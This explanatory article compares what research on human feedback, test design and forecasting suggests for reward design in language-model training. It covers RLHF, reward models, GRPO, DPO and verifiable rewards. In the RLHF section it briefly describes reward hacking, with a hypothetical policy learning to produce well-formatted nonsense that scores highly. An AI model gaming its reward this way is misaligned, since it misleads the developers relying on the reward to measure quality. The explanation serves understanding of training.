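# Discriminating and accurate feedback: what research on human learning suggests for training AI models

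## What is the difference between accurate and discriminating feedback?

Feedback is information a learner receives about a performance, such as the mark on an essay, the distance by which a throw missed, or a piano teacher's correction after a wrong note. Researchers in education and motor learning have long studied which kinds of feedback help people improve. Engineers face much the same question with language models, which are programs that produce text and that learn, in the later stages of their training, from judgements of their answers. In both fields, feedback should be correct, but correct feedback can still teach very little, as a small example of marking shows.

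Suppose the five essays a student writes over a term deserve 52, 58, 63, 70 and 81 marks out of 100, and the pass mark is 50. A teacher who marks only pass or fail correctly passes all five, but the student cannot learn from those verdicts that the last essay was far better than the first, or that anything changed in between. Another teacher gives numbers that are always two or three points too high or too low: 55, 56, 66, 68 and 83. Every mark is wrong, but the essays are in the right order, and the student can see roughly where the big jump came.

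The unsteady teacher was a little lucky. Errors of up to three points could swap two essays by turning 58 into 61 and 63 into 60, or create a tie by turning both 52 and 58 into 55. These two mistakes can't happen together, and every other pair is too far apart to be swapped or tied. Five essays make ten pairs, so at least nine are always in the right order.

### Four properties that vary separately

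Feedback is accurate if it contains nothing false about the performance. It can also be coarse, with few possible values such as pass or fail, or graded, with several ordered values or a continuous score. Discriminating feedback gives different verdicts to performances that differ in quality, within the range the learner now produces. Elaborated feedback goes beyond a verdict or score to explain what was wrong or how to improve.

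A finer scale does not necessarily tell more performances apart, though people tend to assume it must and so confuse the middle two. With only two grades, moving the pass mark from 50 to 60 separates the two weakest essays from the three strongest. But if a scale has six grades, with five below 50 (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) and one above, all five essays get the top grade, and the student learns no more than from a bare pass.

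| Marking | Verdicts on the essays worth 52, 58, 63, 70, 81 | False verdicts | Pairs in the right order, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at 50 | pass, pass, pass, pass, pass | 0 | 0 |
| Pass mark at 60 | fail, fail, pass, pass, pass | 0 | 6 |
| Six grades, five of them below 50 | top grade for all five | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-point bands | 50s, 50s, 60s, 70s, 80s | 0 | 9 |
| Marks two or three points out | 55, 56, 66, 68, 83 | 5 | 10 |

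The clause about the learner's present range matters a good deal. Ten-point bands work well for this student. For a classmate whose five essays all deserve between 61 and 68 they are useless, because every essay falls in the 60s. Pass or fail at 50, useless for the first student, would suit a third who hovers between 40 and 60. Discrimination therefore belongs to a scale and a learner together, and a scale can lose it as the learner improves. (Test designers have a related measure for single questions, item discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.)

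Elaboration can accompany any of these scales. "Your third paragraph asserts what it ought to argue" is as useful beside a bare pass as beside a score of 63. One sports experiment gave scores and elaboration separately. In *Frequent External-Focus Feedback Enhances Motor Learning*, Wulf, Chiviacowsky and colleagues (2010) had 48 children aged 10 to 12 practise a soccer throw-in at a target on the ground. After each throw, the experimenter gave the child a score: 5 for hitting the central square, 3, 2 or 1 for the zones around it, and 0 for missing. The experimenter also chose one of eight corrective statements, such as that the feet should stay on the ground, to address the part of the technique that most needed work. Some groups heard a statement after every throw and others after every third. Two throws with different faults could land in the same zone, and would then earn the same score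 but different statements.

### Two meanings of "accurate"

Most papers on AI training use the word "accurate" in another sense. Much of that work relies on a reward model, a program that learns to score a language model's answers. Researchers who test reward models usually report "accuracy" as the share of answer pairs that the scores put in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as correct only if the scores order the two answers the same way their true qualities do, with a tie only when the qualities are equal. Giving the same score to two unequal answers is therefore an error.

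This measure reverses the ranking of the two teachers. The teacher who wrote nothing false gets none of the ten pairs right, because every pair is a tie between essays of unequal quality, while the teacher whose marks were all wrong gets all ten right. "Ranking accuracy" is a clearer name for the pairwise measure, because "accurate" can then be kept for feedback that contains nothing false.

Perfect ranking accuracy guarantees that unequal answers get unequal scores, but it doesn't determine how large the gaps are, as Razin and colleagues stress. A teacher who gave the essays 60.1, 60.2, 60.3, 60.4 and 60.5 would rank them perfectly and leave the student thinking they were all about the same. Reward variance measures how widely a model's own answers spread in score, which ranking leaves out. As with the learner's present range, the pairs chosen for the test matter too. A reward model may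 rank a benchmark's answers well, but those answers may be quite unlike the ones the model in training now produces.

### How much one verdict can tell

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a verdict can convey. The ceiling is the verdict's entropy, which is the average uncertainty that the verdict removes about itself. The unit is the bit: one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the possible verdicts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

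H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A pass-or-fail verdict has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two grades, when the student passes half the time. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits when the student passes nine times in ten, and to zero when the student always passes, because the verdict is then known in advance. A scale with k grades has an entropy of at most log₂ k bits, which it reaches only when all the grades are equally common. The children's five-value score could therefore carry up to 2.3 bits per throw, and the choice among eight statements up to 3 bits.

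Across the five essays, the pass mark at 60 gives 0.97 bits per essay and the ten-point bands give 1.92. The pass mark at 50 gives zero bits, and so does the six-grade scale, even though it has more grades than a pass mark does.

Feedback can have high entropy without being good. If a teacher passed or failed each essay by tossing a coin, each verdict would have one bit of entropy but give no information about the essay. The information a verdict gives about quality is its entropy minus the part that comes from the marker's own noise. Entropy is therefore only an upper limit on how much feedback can tell a learner.

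Five essays can be ranked in 120 different orders, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits of information. Five pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most five bits, so they can never settle the order, wherever the pass mark is set. A judge can settle it by comparing essays two at a time and naming the better one. Each of these verdicts is as coarse as pass or fail, with two possible values, but it doesn't depend on a pass mark that could be set in the wrong place. Seven well-chosen comparisons are always enough to sort five essays, provided the judge makes no mistakes.

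### How language models learn from verdicts

Comparisons of this kind are the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models after they have learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as recent computer science. The method has a few steps, which Patel (2025) explains from scratch in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*.

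A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating. The same prompt can therefore produce many answers, some more likely than others. Researchers call the model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers, the policy. Engineers usually begin by training it on examples of good answers. Then they have it produce two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so some developers have another AI model do the judging. In one early version, the judging model followed a written list of principles.

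The comparisons then serve to train the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Nobody has told it what the numbers should be. The Bradley-Terry formula connects them to the choices people made:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B score the same, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(winner preferred to loser) averaged over all the comparisons.

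The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 1,000 to every score leaves each predicted choice the same. A reward model's score of 3.1 therefore isn't true or false in the way a mark of 63 is, which is a fair reason to judge reward models by how they rank. The formula also shows how coarse verdicts can add up to graded ones. If judges prefer A to B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is about one point, and a more lopsided split gives a wider gap. The size of the gap comes from the judges' disagreement, because if they were unanimous about a pair, the formula alone would push the two scores apart without limit.

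The reward model is then used to train the policy, usually by policy gradient. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a small change to the policy's parameters makes answers that score above a baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. The difference between an answer's reward and the baseline is called its advantage. In group relative policy optimisation, a popular variant, the baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

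Suppose the five essays are five answers that one model gave to one prompt, and their marks are the rewards. Subtracting the average of 64.8 gives advantages of −12.8, −6.8, −1.8, +5.2 and +16.2, so training pushes hardest towards the last essay and hardest away from the first. With the unsteady teacher's marks, the average is 65.6 and the advantages are −10.6, −9.6, +0.4, +2.4 and +17.4. Training now pushes slightly towards the third essay instead of away from it, but still pushes the right way on the other four. With pass or fail at 50, all five essays correctly pass and earn a reward of 1. The average is then also 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these verdicts.

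In the group-average variant, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a sound line of reasoning that ends in a slip loses probability along with the slip. The advantage is just a number, with no explanation of which part of the answer was wrong. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Patel explains why with a deliberately extreme example in which a reward model trained only on comparisons between good answers may have learned to reward neat formatting, and a policy trained to raise its scores could end up writing well-formatted nonsense. Raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

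Direct preference optimisation uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers but does not train a separate reward model. Instead, it calculates each answer's score from the policy's own probabilities. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began, multiplied by a constant. The method puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

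For some tasks a program can check the result, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This kind of feedback, called a verifiable reward, needs no human judge or reward model. It is accurate if the check is sound, but it is often just 1 or 0, which is about as coarse as feedback can be. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes training a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so the whole run supplied at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Freezing the original eight-billion-parameter model and training only an add-on of about three million parameters worked as well as retraining everything, as the researchers had expected from the bit count.

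This kind of training works very well even though it supplies so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that labels itself speculative, offers an explanation. Predicting text supplies information at every token, but most of it has little to do with succeeding at a given task. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit for a whole answer, but that bit is entirely about success. The post points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers provides far more bits but tends to work less well. Its explanation for this is a hypothesis without experimental support, and the overall argument assumes that the reward measures the right thing. By this argument, how well coarse rewards work also depends on how much the model already knows. They can improve a model that sometimes solves the problem, but they could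 not teach it a language from scratch, and when almost every attempt fails, each reward supplies far less than one bit on average.

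## How do test designers check that a mark tells performances apart?

A reward that a model almost never earns is like an exam question that nearly everybody gets wrong. An examiner can mark every answer to such a question correctly and still learn little about the students. Test designers have worked on this problem for about a century, and they can measure how well a question or a scale distinguishes between test-takers.

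### Questions that separate students

The simplest check compares one question with the rest of the test. If the question separates strong students from weak ones, the students who get it right should also do better on the other questions. Exam-scoring software at the University of Washington therefore measures item discrimination as the correlation between students' results on one question and their total scores on the others.

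Suppose six students score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points on the rest of a short test. If only the top three get a true-or-false question right, its correlation with the other scores is 0.88. If only the students with 1, 3 and 6 points get it right, the correlation is −0.10, which is close to zero. If all six get it right, the question can't distinguish between them. The correlation also reveals mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong in the first case, the top three students would lose the point, the bottom three would gain it, and the correlation would be −0.88. The share of students marked right would be 50% with either key, so it would not reveal the mistake.

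These figures depend on who sat the test. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* warns that a question's difficulty, measured as the share of correct answers, does not carry over to groups of different ability. The same goes for the correlation: a question that separates beginners may separate nobody in an advanced class. Item response theory, to which Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001) is an introduction, deals with this by placing students and questions on one scale. In its two-parameter model, the chance that a student answers correctly is

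P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences, with a student and a question in place of two answers. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The curve is steepest at that point, with a slope of a/4.

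A question is useful to an examiner if a small difference in ability changes the chance of success a lot, compared with the luck in any single answer. The usual measure of this, which Newsom (2025) sets out in a course handout, is called information. It is the slope of the curve squared, divided by P(1 − P), the variance of a right-or-wrong result. The slope is aP(1 − P), so the information comes to

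I = a²P(1 − P)

If a = 2 and a student has ability 0, a question of difficulty 0 gives P = 0.5 and information of 4 × 0.25 = 1. A question of difficulty 3 gives P ≈ 0.0025 and information of about 0.01. The examiner would need about a hundred of the harder questions to learn as much as from one of the easier ones, even with no marking errors.

Information adds up over a test, so the difference is easy to see with 25 questions. If all of them have difficulty 3, the student of ability 0 gets every one wrong 94% of the time, and a weaker student, of ability −1, does so 99% of the time. Both will almost certainly get the same mark of zero, and it will be correct. If the 25 questions have difficulty 0 instead, the first student gets 12 or 13 right on average and the second about 3.

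A question with a high value of a is informative mainly about students whose ability is near its difficulty. A University of Iowa (2020) guide compares three questions with discriminations of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6 and difficulties of −1, 1 and 2. For a student of ability 2, the first question, which has the highest discrimination, gives information of 0.0035, while the third, which has the lowest, gives 0.09, or about 26 times as much. A question gives the most information about a student who has an even chance of answering it correctly, but a 50% success rate need not be the best for practice.

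### Forecasts that are right but useless

Forecasts can be mostly correct without being informative. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for the central and eastern United States had been correct, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996). But tornadoes are so rare that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would also be right almost every time.

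Modern forecasters usually give probabilities, and a common way to grade them is the Brier score. For each day, it takes the forecast probability of rain, subtracts 1 if it rained or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average over all days, and lower is better. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

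The uncertainty depends only on the weather. If it rains on a share ō of all days, the uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). The other two terms come from sorting the days by what the forecaster said. Suppose the forecaster said P_k on n_k of the N days, and it rained on a share o_k of those. Then

calibration error = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − P_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)²

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days they gave a 60% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort days into groups that differ in how often it rains. Meteorologists often call the calibration term "reliability", a word that test designers use for something else.

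In a place where it rains on 30% of days, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table compares four forecasters. The last three correctly sort the days into two halves, one with rain on 60% of days and one with no rain.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% for the wetter half, 0% for the dry half | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
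| 70% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 90% and 40% | 0.125 | 0.09 | 0.245 |

The first forecaster, who says 30% every day, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The third gives the wrong probability every day and still scores far better. The fourth scores worse than the first because large calibration errors outweigh good sorting. But anyone who keeps a record of the fourth forecaster's results can learn to read 90% as 60% and 40% as 0%, which improves the score to 0.12. Relabelling can't make the first forecaster's predictions more useful, because they are the same every day. A pass mark that every essay clears likewise gives no information about which essays are better.

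Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, uses this relabelling to calculate the terms. The calibration error is how much relabelling improves the forecast's score, and the resolution is how much better the relabelled forecast scores than a simple fallback forecast. The resolution therefore depends on the fallback chosen. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a counterpart of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees against a fallback that used only the long-run spread of temperatures. But summers had been getting warmer, so the previous summer was already a fair guide to the next one, and the resolution fell to 0.043 degrees against a fallback that used it. A mark, like a forecast, is useful only to the extent that it adds to what its user could already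 work out.

### What a pass mark throws away

A pass mark discards differences between scores, and Cohen (1983) calculated in *The Cost of Dichotomization* how much this weakens correlations. Suppose a researcher measures the correlation between exam scores and another measurement, such as later earnings, and both follow a bell curve. If the researcher replaces the scores with "above average" and "below average", the correlation shrinks to 0.798 times its former value. The share of the variation in earnings that the scores account for is the square of the correlation, so it falls to 64% of what it was.

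The multiplier for a cut is h/√(p(1 − p)), where h is the height of the bell curve at the cut and p is the share of people on one side of it. It is largest when the cut is at the average. When the cut is one standard deviation from the average, with 84% of people on one side, the split accounts for 44% as much variation as the full scores. At one and a half standard deviations, it accounts for 27% as much.

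Cohen also expressed the loss as a number of participants. With 80 participants and a true correlation of 0.30, a study has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. Splitting the scores at the average reduces this to 57%, the same chance as a study with 50 participants that uses the full scores, so the split has the same effect as discarding 30 participants. Over a range of similar cases, the loss is about 38% of the sample for a split at the average and 55% for a split one standard deviation away.

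Random measurement error also weakens correlations, but Cohen treats it as a separate problem, because a cut reduces a correlation by the same proportion whether the original scores are noisy or perfect. Cohen therefore rejects the argument that a crude split is good enough for a crude measurement, since the split adds its own loss to the existing error. Psychiatric researchers, Cohen writes, often put the cut near the extreme of a symptom scale to be sure that everyone above it is a clear case, but a cut there weakens correlations the most.

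The exact figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, and Cohen allows that with real data the multipliers may be 1% to 15% higher. Nearly twenty years later, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, found that researchers still commonly split scores in social, developmental and clinical psychology.

### How many points a scale needs

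The same arithmetic shows why adding more grades to a scale soon adds little information. If scores follow a bell curve, and each grade covers an equal share of people and is assigned their average score, two grades preserve 64% of the variation, three preserve 79%, four 86% and seven 93%. An infinitely fine scale could preserve only 7 percentage points more than seven grades. These figures assume that the person using the scale makes no mistakes, but people find it hard to use very fine scales consistently.

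Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they knew, such as promptness of service. Each person used eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. To measure test-retest reliability, the researchers had 129 of them repeat the ratings one to three weeks later and correlated the two sets of scores. They also checked how well each scale separated people who gave the place a high overall rating from those who gave it a low one, using a t statistic, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores relative to its margin of error.

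| Points on the scale | Test-retest reliability | Separation of high and low raters (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 22.2 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 22.3 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 |

Scales with two to four points did worst on both measures, and adding points beyond about seven helped little. The 101-point scale was significantly less repeatable than the eight- and nine-point scales, although it separated the two groups about as well as any. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people wrote down a number for the 101-point scale but circled one for all the others.

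Many of the differences are too small to be sure of. For separation, the only significant ones were between the three-point scale and the 9- and 101-point scales. The separation figures also use the sum of five ratings, which helps the two-point scale somewhat. Five two-way answers have six possible totals, so the sum restores some of the gradation that each answer lacks. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed. Preston and Colman cite a 1971 study by Matell and Jacoby in which the number of scale points, from 2 to 19, made no difference to reliability or validity, and several others that favoured five or seven points.

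Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, recommend between four and seven categories. They add that a scale should not have more points than its users can tell apart, because the extra points may only introduce errors. Both studies are about people filling in questionnaires. An expert marking an essay may be able to use more points, so developers choosing rating scales for AI training data can't assume that seven is the right maximum.

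### Markers who use the same scale differently

Even on a well-chosen scale, marks depend on how lenient or severe the examiner is. An examiner who adds five marks to every script still ranks those scripts correctly, but the ranking goes wrong when an exam board combines them with scripts marked by a stricter colleague.

Other examiners avoid the ends of the scale and bunch their marks in the middle. If the five essays are worth 52, 58, 63, 70 and 81, one of these examiners might give them 64, 64, 65, 66 and 67. The essays stay in order except that the first two tie, but the last essay's improvement over the fourth shrinks from 11 marks to one.

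A halo effect occurs when an examiner's impression of one quality influences the marks for others. Suppose an essay has a strong argument and poor spelling, and an examiner who admires the argument gives it 8 out of 10 for both. The total may still rank the essay sensibly against others, but the student can't tell from the marks which of the two needs work.

An exam board can correct much of the leniency and some of the bunching by subtracting each examiner's average mark from all of that examiner's marks and dividing by the standard deviation of those marks. This works if the board hands out scripts at random, because otherwise an examiner who got the best students would look lenient. The adjustment can't separate the two essays that both got 64, and it doesn't correct halo, which distorts the pattern of marks within a script.

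Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested the correction on 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at 16. Seventeen examiners had each marked all 150. They took one examiner's mark at random for each essay and checked how well these marks agreed with the pupils' results in other English assessments. Correcting for each examiner's average and spread improved the agreement, without anyone rereading an essay.

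### Comparing scripts in pairs

A more radical remedy is to stop giving marks and compare scripts instead. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two scripts and says only which is better. A statistical model then turns many such verdicts, from many judges, into a score for each script. This is a modern version of a method from the 1920s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale from comparisons alone. He used it to measure things such as the excellence of handwriting and the seriousness of crimes. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, argues for using comparative judgement in exams. He points out that marking is little more than two centuries old, and that examiners adopted it mainly to cope with growing numbers of candidates.

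Pollitt's main statistical argument is that a judge's severity cancels out when the judge compares two scripts. A strict judge may think both are poor and a lenient one may think both are good, but they can still agree on which is better. The Bradley-Terry formula reflects this because it uses only the difference between the two scripts' scores. Comparison also prevents marks from bunching, because judges don't place scripts on a scale.

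*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the large trial that brought the method into schools. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons among 357 portfolios of design work, covering fewer than 6% of the possible pairs. To manage with so few, the software chose the pairs adaptively. For the first four rounds it matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as chess tournaments do, then portfolios with similar estimated scores.

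The reason for this is again the information formula. If one script has a chance P of winning, a comparison gives P(1 − P) of information, which is greatest when the two scripts are evenly matched. Pollitt's team aimed for pairs in which the stronger script would win about two times in three. This made judging easier and kept 90% of the information of an even match.

The results looked excellent. Test designers usually report the reliability of such a scale as

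reliability = 1 − (typical uncertainty of a score / spread of the scores)²

In the portfolio trial the spread was 4.45 times the uncertainty, giving a reliability of 0.95. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.97 for a set of geography essays.

### Reliability out of nothing

Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, suspected that the adaptive pairing was producing these figures and tested the idea by simulation. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that the method can give reliabilities above 0.8 even when the data are random.

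This could happen even if judges decided by tossing coins. After four rounds, about one script in sixteen has won every time by luck, and about one in sixteen has lost every time. The software then matches the lucky scripts mainly with one another. Each wins about half of these comparisons, which is what the model predicts for a strong script among other strong ones, so the high scores stay high. Comparing the lucky scripts with the unlucky ones would expose the mistake, since the lucky ones would win only half of those comparisons too, but adaptive pairing rarely makes them. The scores end up widely spread, and the reliability formula counts that spread as real differences in quality.

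The inflation also appears in data from real judges. On the 150 GCSE essays, adaptive comparisons gave a reported reliability of 0.97 and comparisons between random pairs gave 0.72. More reliable scores should agree more closely with the pupils' other English results, but Benton and Gallacher found that the adaptive scores agreed less closely. Kimbell describes two teams of judges who ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The reported reliability was 0.95, so the two teams' scores should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at 0.64. In two earlier studies of mathematics scripts, the correlations were closer to the reported reliabilities, at 0.86 and 0.87 compared with about 0.9.

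The software's developers accepted the criticism. They proposed keeping the two scripts at least 1.5 points apart on the model's scale, so that the stronger one should win about 82% of the time, and running at least 15 rounds before trusting the reliability figure. Bramley considers this sensible but still asks whether it would be simpler to pair scripts at random and accept a few more rounds. By the information formula, a comparison at that distance gives only 60% as much information as one between evenly matched scripts, so the remedy loses much of the efficiency that adaptive pairing was meant to provide.

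The objection is to how the software picks the pairs, and comparative judgement works without adaptive pairing. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons from a range of disciplines. They conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also find the usual reliability figure is a fair guide to whether different judges would agree, provided researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

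### Is it the comparing that helps?

Supporters of comparative judgement often also argue that people are better at comparing things than at rating them one by one. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) finds little evidence for this in the literature on exams. Many papers quote the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that every judgement is a comparison, but they seldom mention that he thought such comparisons "little better than ordinal". People could also take in Thurstone's materials almost at a glance, whereas a judge comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up judging each against a private standard.

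Benton and Gallacher tested whether seeing essays side by side helped by constructing artificial comparisons from ordinary marks. They took each pair of essays that a judge had compared in the random-pairs study, looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given both, and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then analysed these artificial verdicts with the same kind of statistical model. The resulting scores agreed with the pupils' other English results about as well as scores from real comparisons did, so seeing the essays side by side had added nothing measurable. The benefit came from having about 13 verdicts from different people on each essay, and from the model that combined them.

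Comparing essays didn't save time either. Each comparison took 3.5 minutes, while the researchers roughly estimated that marking one essay took 7. With so many comparisons, the method needed about as much time per essay as three examiners marking it separately, but it predicted the other results only about as well as two examiners did. This is one study of one kind of essay, and its judges were experienced markers, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit elsewhere. But it suggests that an exam board with a fixed amount of examiners' time should first consider adding a second marker and correcting for differences in examiners' severity.

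### What an examiner learns and what a student learns

All these statistics describe what someone reading the marks can infer about the students. An examiner has hundreds of scripts and records of how each marker behaves, and can use them to correct for a severe marker or combine many coarse verdicts. A student usually has one mark and no such records. If an essay wins six of its ten comparisons, the examiner has a useful estimate of its quality, but the student hasn't seen the other essays and doesn't know what the four that beat theirs did better.

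Item response theory also treats a student's ability as fixed during a test. That is reasonable in an exam, but teaching is supposed to change ability, and a question's information does not measure whether seeing the result changes it. Kimbell reports that some teachers have had students act as judges in the classroom, choosing the better of two pieces of work and explaining why. The students may well learn something from the arguments that follow about what counts as good work. The reliability of the resulting scale would not measure how much they learned, since at best it shows how far they agreed on which work was better.

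## Do people learn a skill better from graded feedback than from right-or-wrong feedback?

Psychologists first studied this question by varying the feedback people got on very simple movements and measuring their later attempts. They chose simple movements because an experimenter can measure each attempt exactly and control what the learner finds out about it. In 1932, Trowbridge and Cason had 60 blindfolded adults each try to draw 100 lines of a set length. After each line, some heard nothing, some heard a nonsense syllable, some heard "right" or "wrong", and some heard how much too long or too short the line was. The last group did best, according to *Knowledge of Results Precision and Learning* (Mendes and Godinho, 1994), a review of 31 such studies.

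Researchers call this feedback knowledge of results, meaning information given after a movement about how its outcome compared with the goal. Trowbridge and Cason measured its effect only during practice. A person who hears that a line was half an inch too long can shorten the next one without having learned what the right length feels like. To distinguish lasting learning from this kind of correction, researchers use a retention test, which is given later and usually without feedback. The comparison with the right-or-wrong group is also limited because the most successful group heard both the direction and the size of their errors, and either could explain their advantage.

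A modern version of the experiment, *Changing the type of knowledge of results affects the learning* (2021), added tests on the following day. Its 48 participants practised drawing lines in four groups, which received no feedback, vague verbal feedback, precise verbal feedback or visual feedback. The next day, the only clear difference was that the visual group did better than the group with no feedback. With about a dozen people per group, the study could detect only a large difference, so precise verbal feedback may still be better than vague verbal feedback.

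### How much precision helps

More precise feedback usually improves performance during practice, but there is less evidence that it improves lasting learning. Mendes and Godinho list 26 practice results for adults, and more precise feedback helped in 16 of them. They list only 12 retention results for adults, and it helped in five and made no detectable difference in the other seven. These counts are crude, because many of the experiments were small and could easily have missed a real benefit. The counts also combine different comparisons, including a few between true and false scores.

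Learners seem able to use precise feedback only up to a point. In *Effects of precision of information feedback upon acquisition of a motor skill*, Smoll (1972) asked 45 people to roll a bowling ball at 70% of their maximum speed. After each of 60 rolls, Smoll gave one group the time to the nearest hundredth of a second, one group the time to the nearest tenth, and one group a description without numbers. Both groups given numbers did better than the third, but the group given hundredths did no better than the group given tenths. This is probably because people can't control a bowling ball to within a hundredth of a second, so the extra digit mostly reflected random variation in their rolls. Smoll did not test retention.

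Rogers (1974) found signs that overly precise feedback could do harm. In a timing task with 45 adults, an intermediate level of precision gave the best results, although in a knob-turning task with 80 adults, more precision was better. Each person had only ten practice attempts, and neither experiment had a retention test. Salmoni, Ross and colleagues (1983) later argued that very precise feedback had been a handicap only because people didn't understand the units. They ran two experiments with retention tests. In one, which included feedback both with and without numbers, more precision helped during practice and afterwards. In the other, which compared only numbers of different precision, it made no difference. This agrees with Smoll's result that replacing words with numbers can help but adding more digits may not.

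Feedback seems to become too precise for children sooner than for adults. In a 1979 experiment by Thomas, Mitchell and Solmon with 54 children, more precise feedback made the children worse at positioning a handle, both during practice and in a later test. Mendes and Godinho suggest that children need more time than adults to work out what a number means for the next attempt.

In two experiments, people who received more precise feedback did no better during practice but did better on a later retention test without feedback. Magill and Wood (1986) had 19 adults make 100 attempts at a precisely timed movement with feedback and then 20 without it. Reeve, Dornier and Weeks (1990) gave 48 adults 31 practice attempts at a positioning task and then ten without feedback. If these researchers had measured only practice, as Trowbridge and Cason did, they would have found no benefit from the extra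 precision.

### Direction and distance

*Influence of three accuracy levels of knowledge of results on motor skill* (Núñez Sánchez and Gálvez González, 2010) reports that Magill and Wood's less precise feedback gave the direction of the error, so the later advantage of numerical feedback must have come from including the size of the error. Direction alone is enough while a learner is far off and needs large corrections, but it doesn't help a learner who is nearly right judge how small the next correction should be. In an earlier experiment with an unseen handle, which measured performance only during practice, Reeve and Magill (1981) also found that direction was more useful at first and that people needed some experience before they could use distance.

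Núñez Sánchez and Gálvez González compared three kinds of feedback by having 180 blindfolded physical education students throw a tennis ball at a target three metres away and 36 centimetres deep. Sixty students heard only whether they had hit the target. Another 60 also heard whether a miss was long or short, and the remaining 60 heard both that and how many centimetres they had missed by. Each student made 24 practice throws with feedback. They also took a test of six throws without feedback before practice, immediately after it, and 15 minutes later.

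| Feedback during practice | Hits before | Hits just after | Hits 15 minutes later | Spread of typical errors before | Spread just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 13% | 28% | 21% | 120 cm | 114 cm |
| Direction of a miss | 16% | 30% | 28% | 106 cm | 22 cm |
| Direction and distance | 16% | 31% | 34% | 101 cm | 26 cm |

The hit rates suggest a modest benefit from hearing the direction. The three groups were almost equal just after practice. Fifteen minutes later, both groups that had heard the direction hit significantly more often than the hit-or-miss group, but did not differ significantly from each other. Over six throws, a 34% hit rate is about two hits and a 21% hit rate is about one and a quarter.

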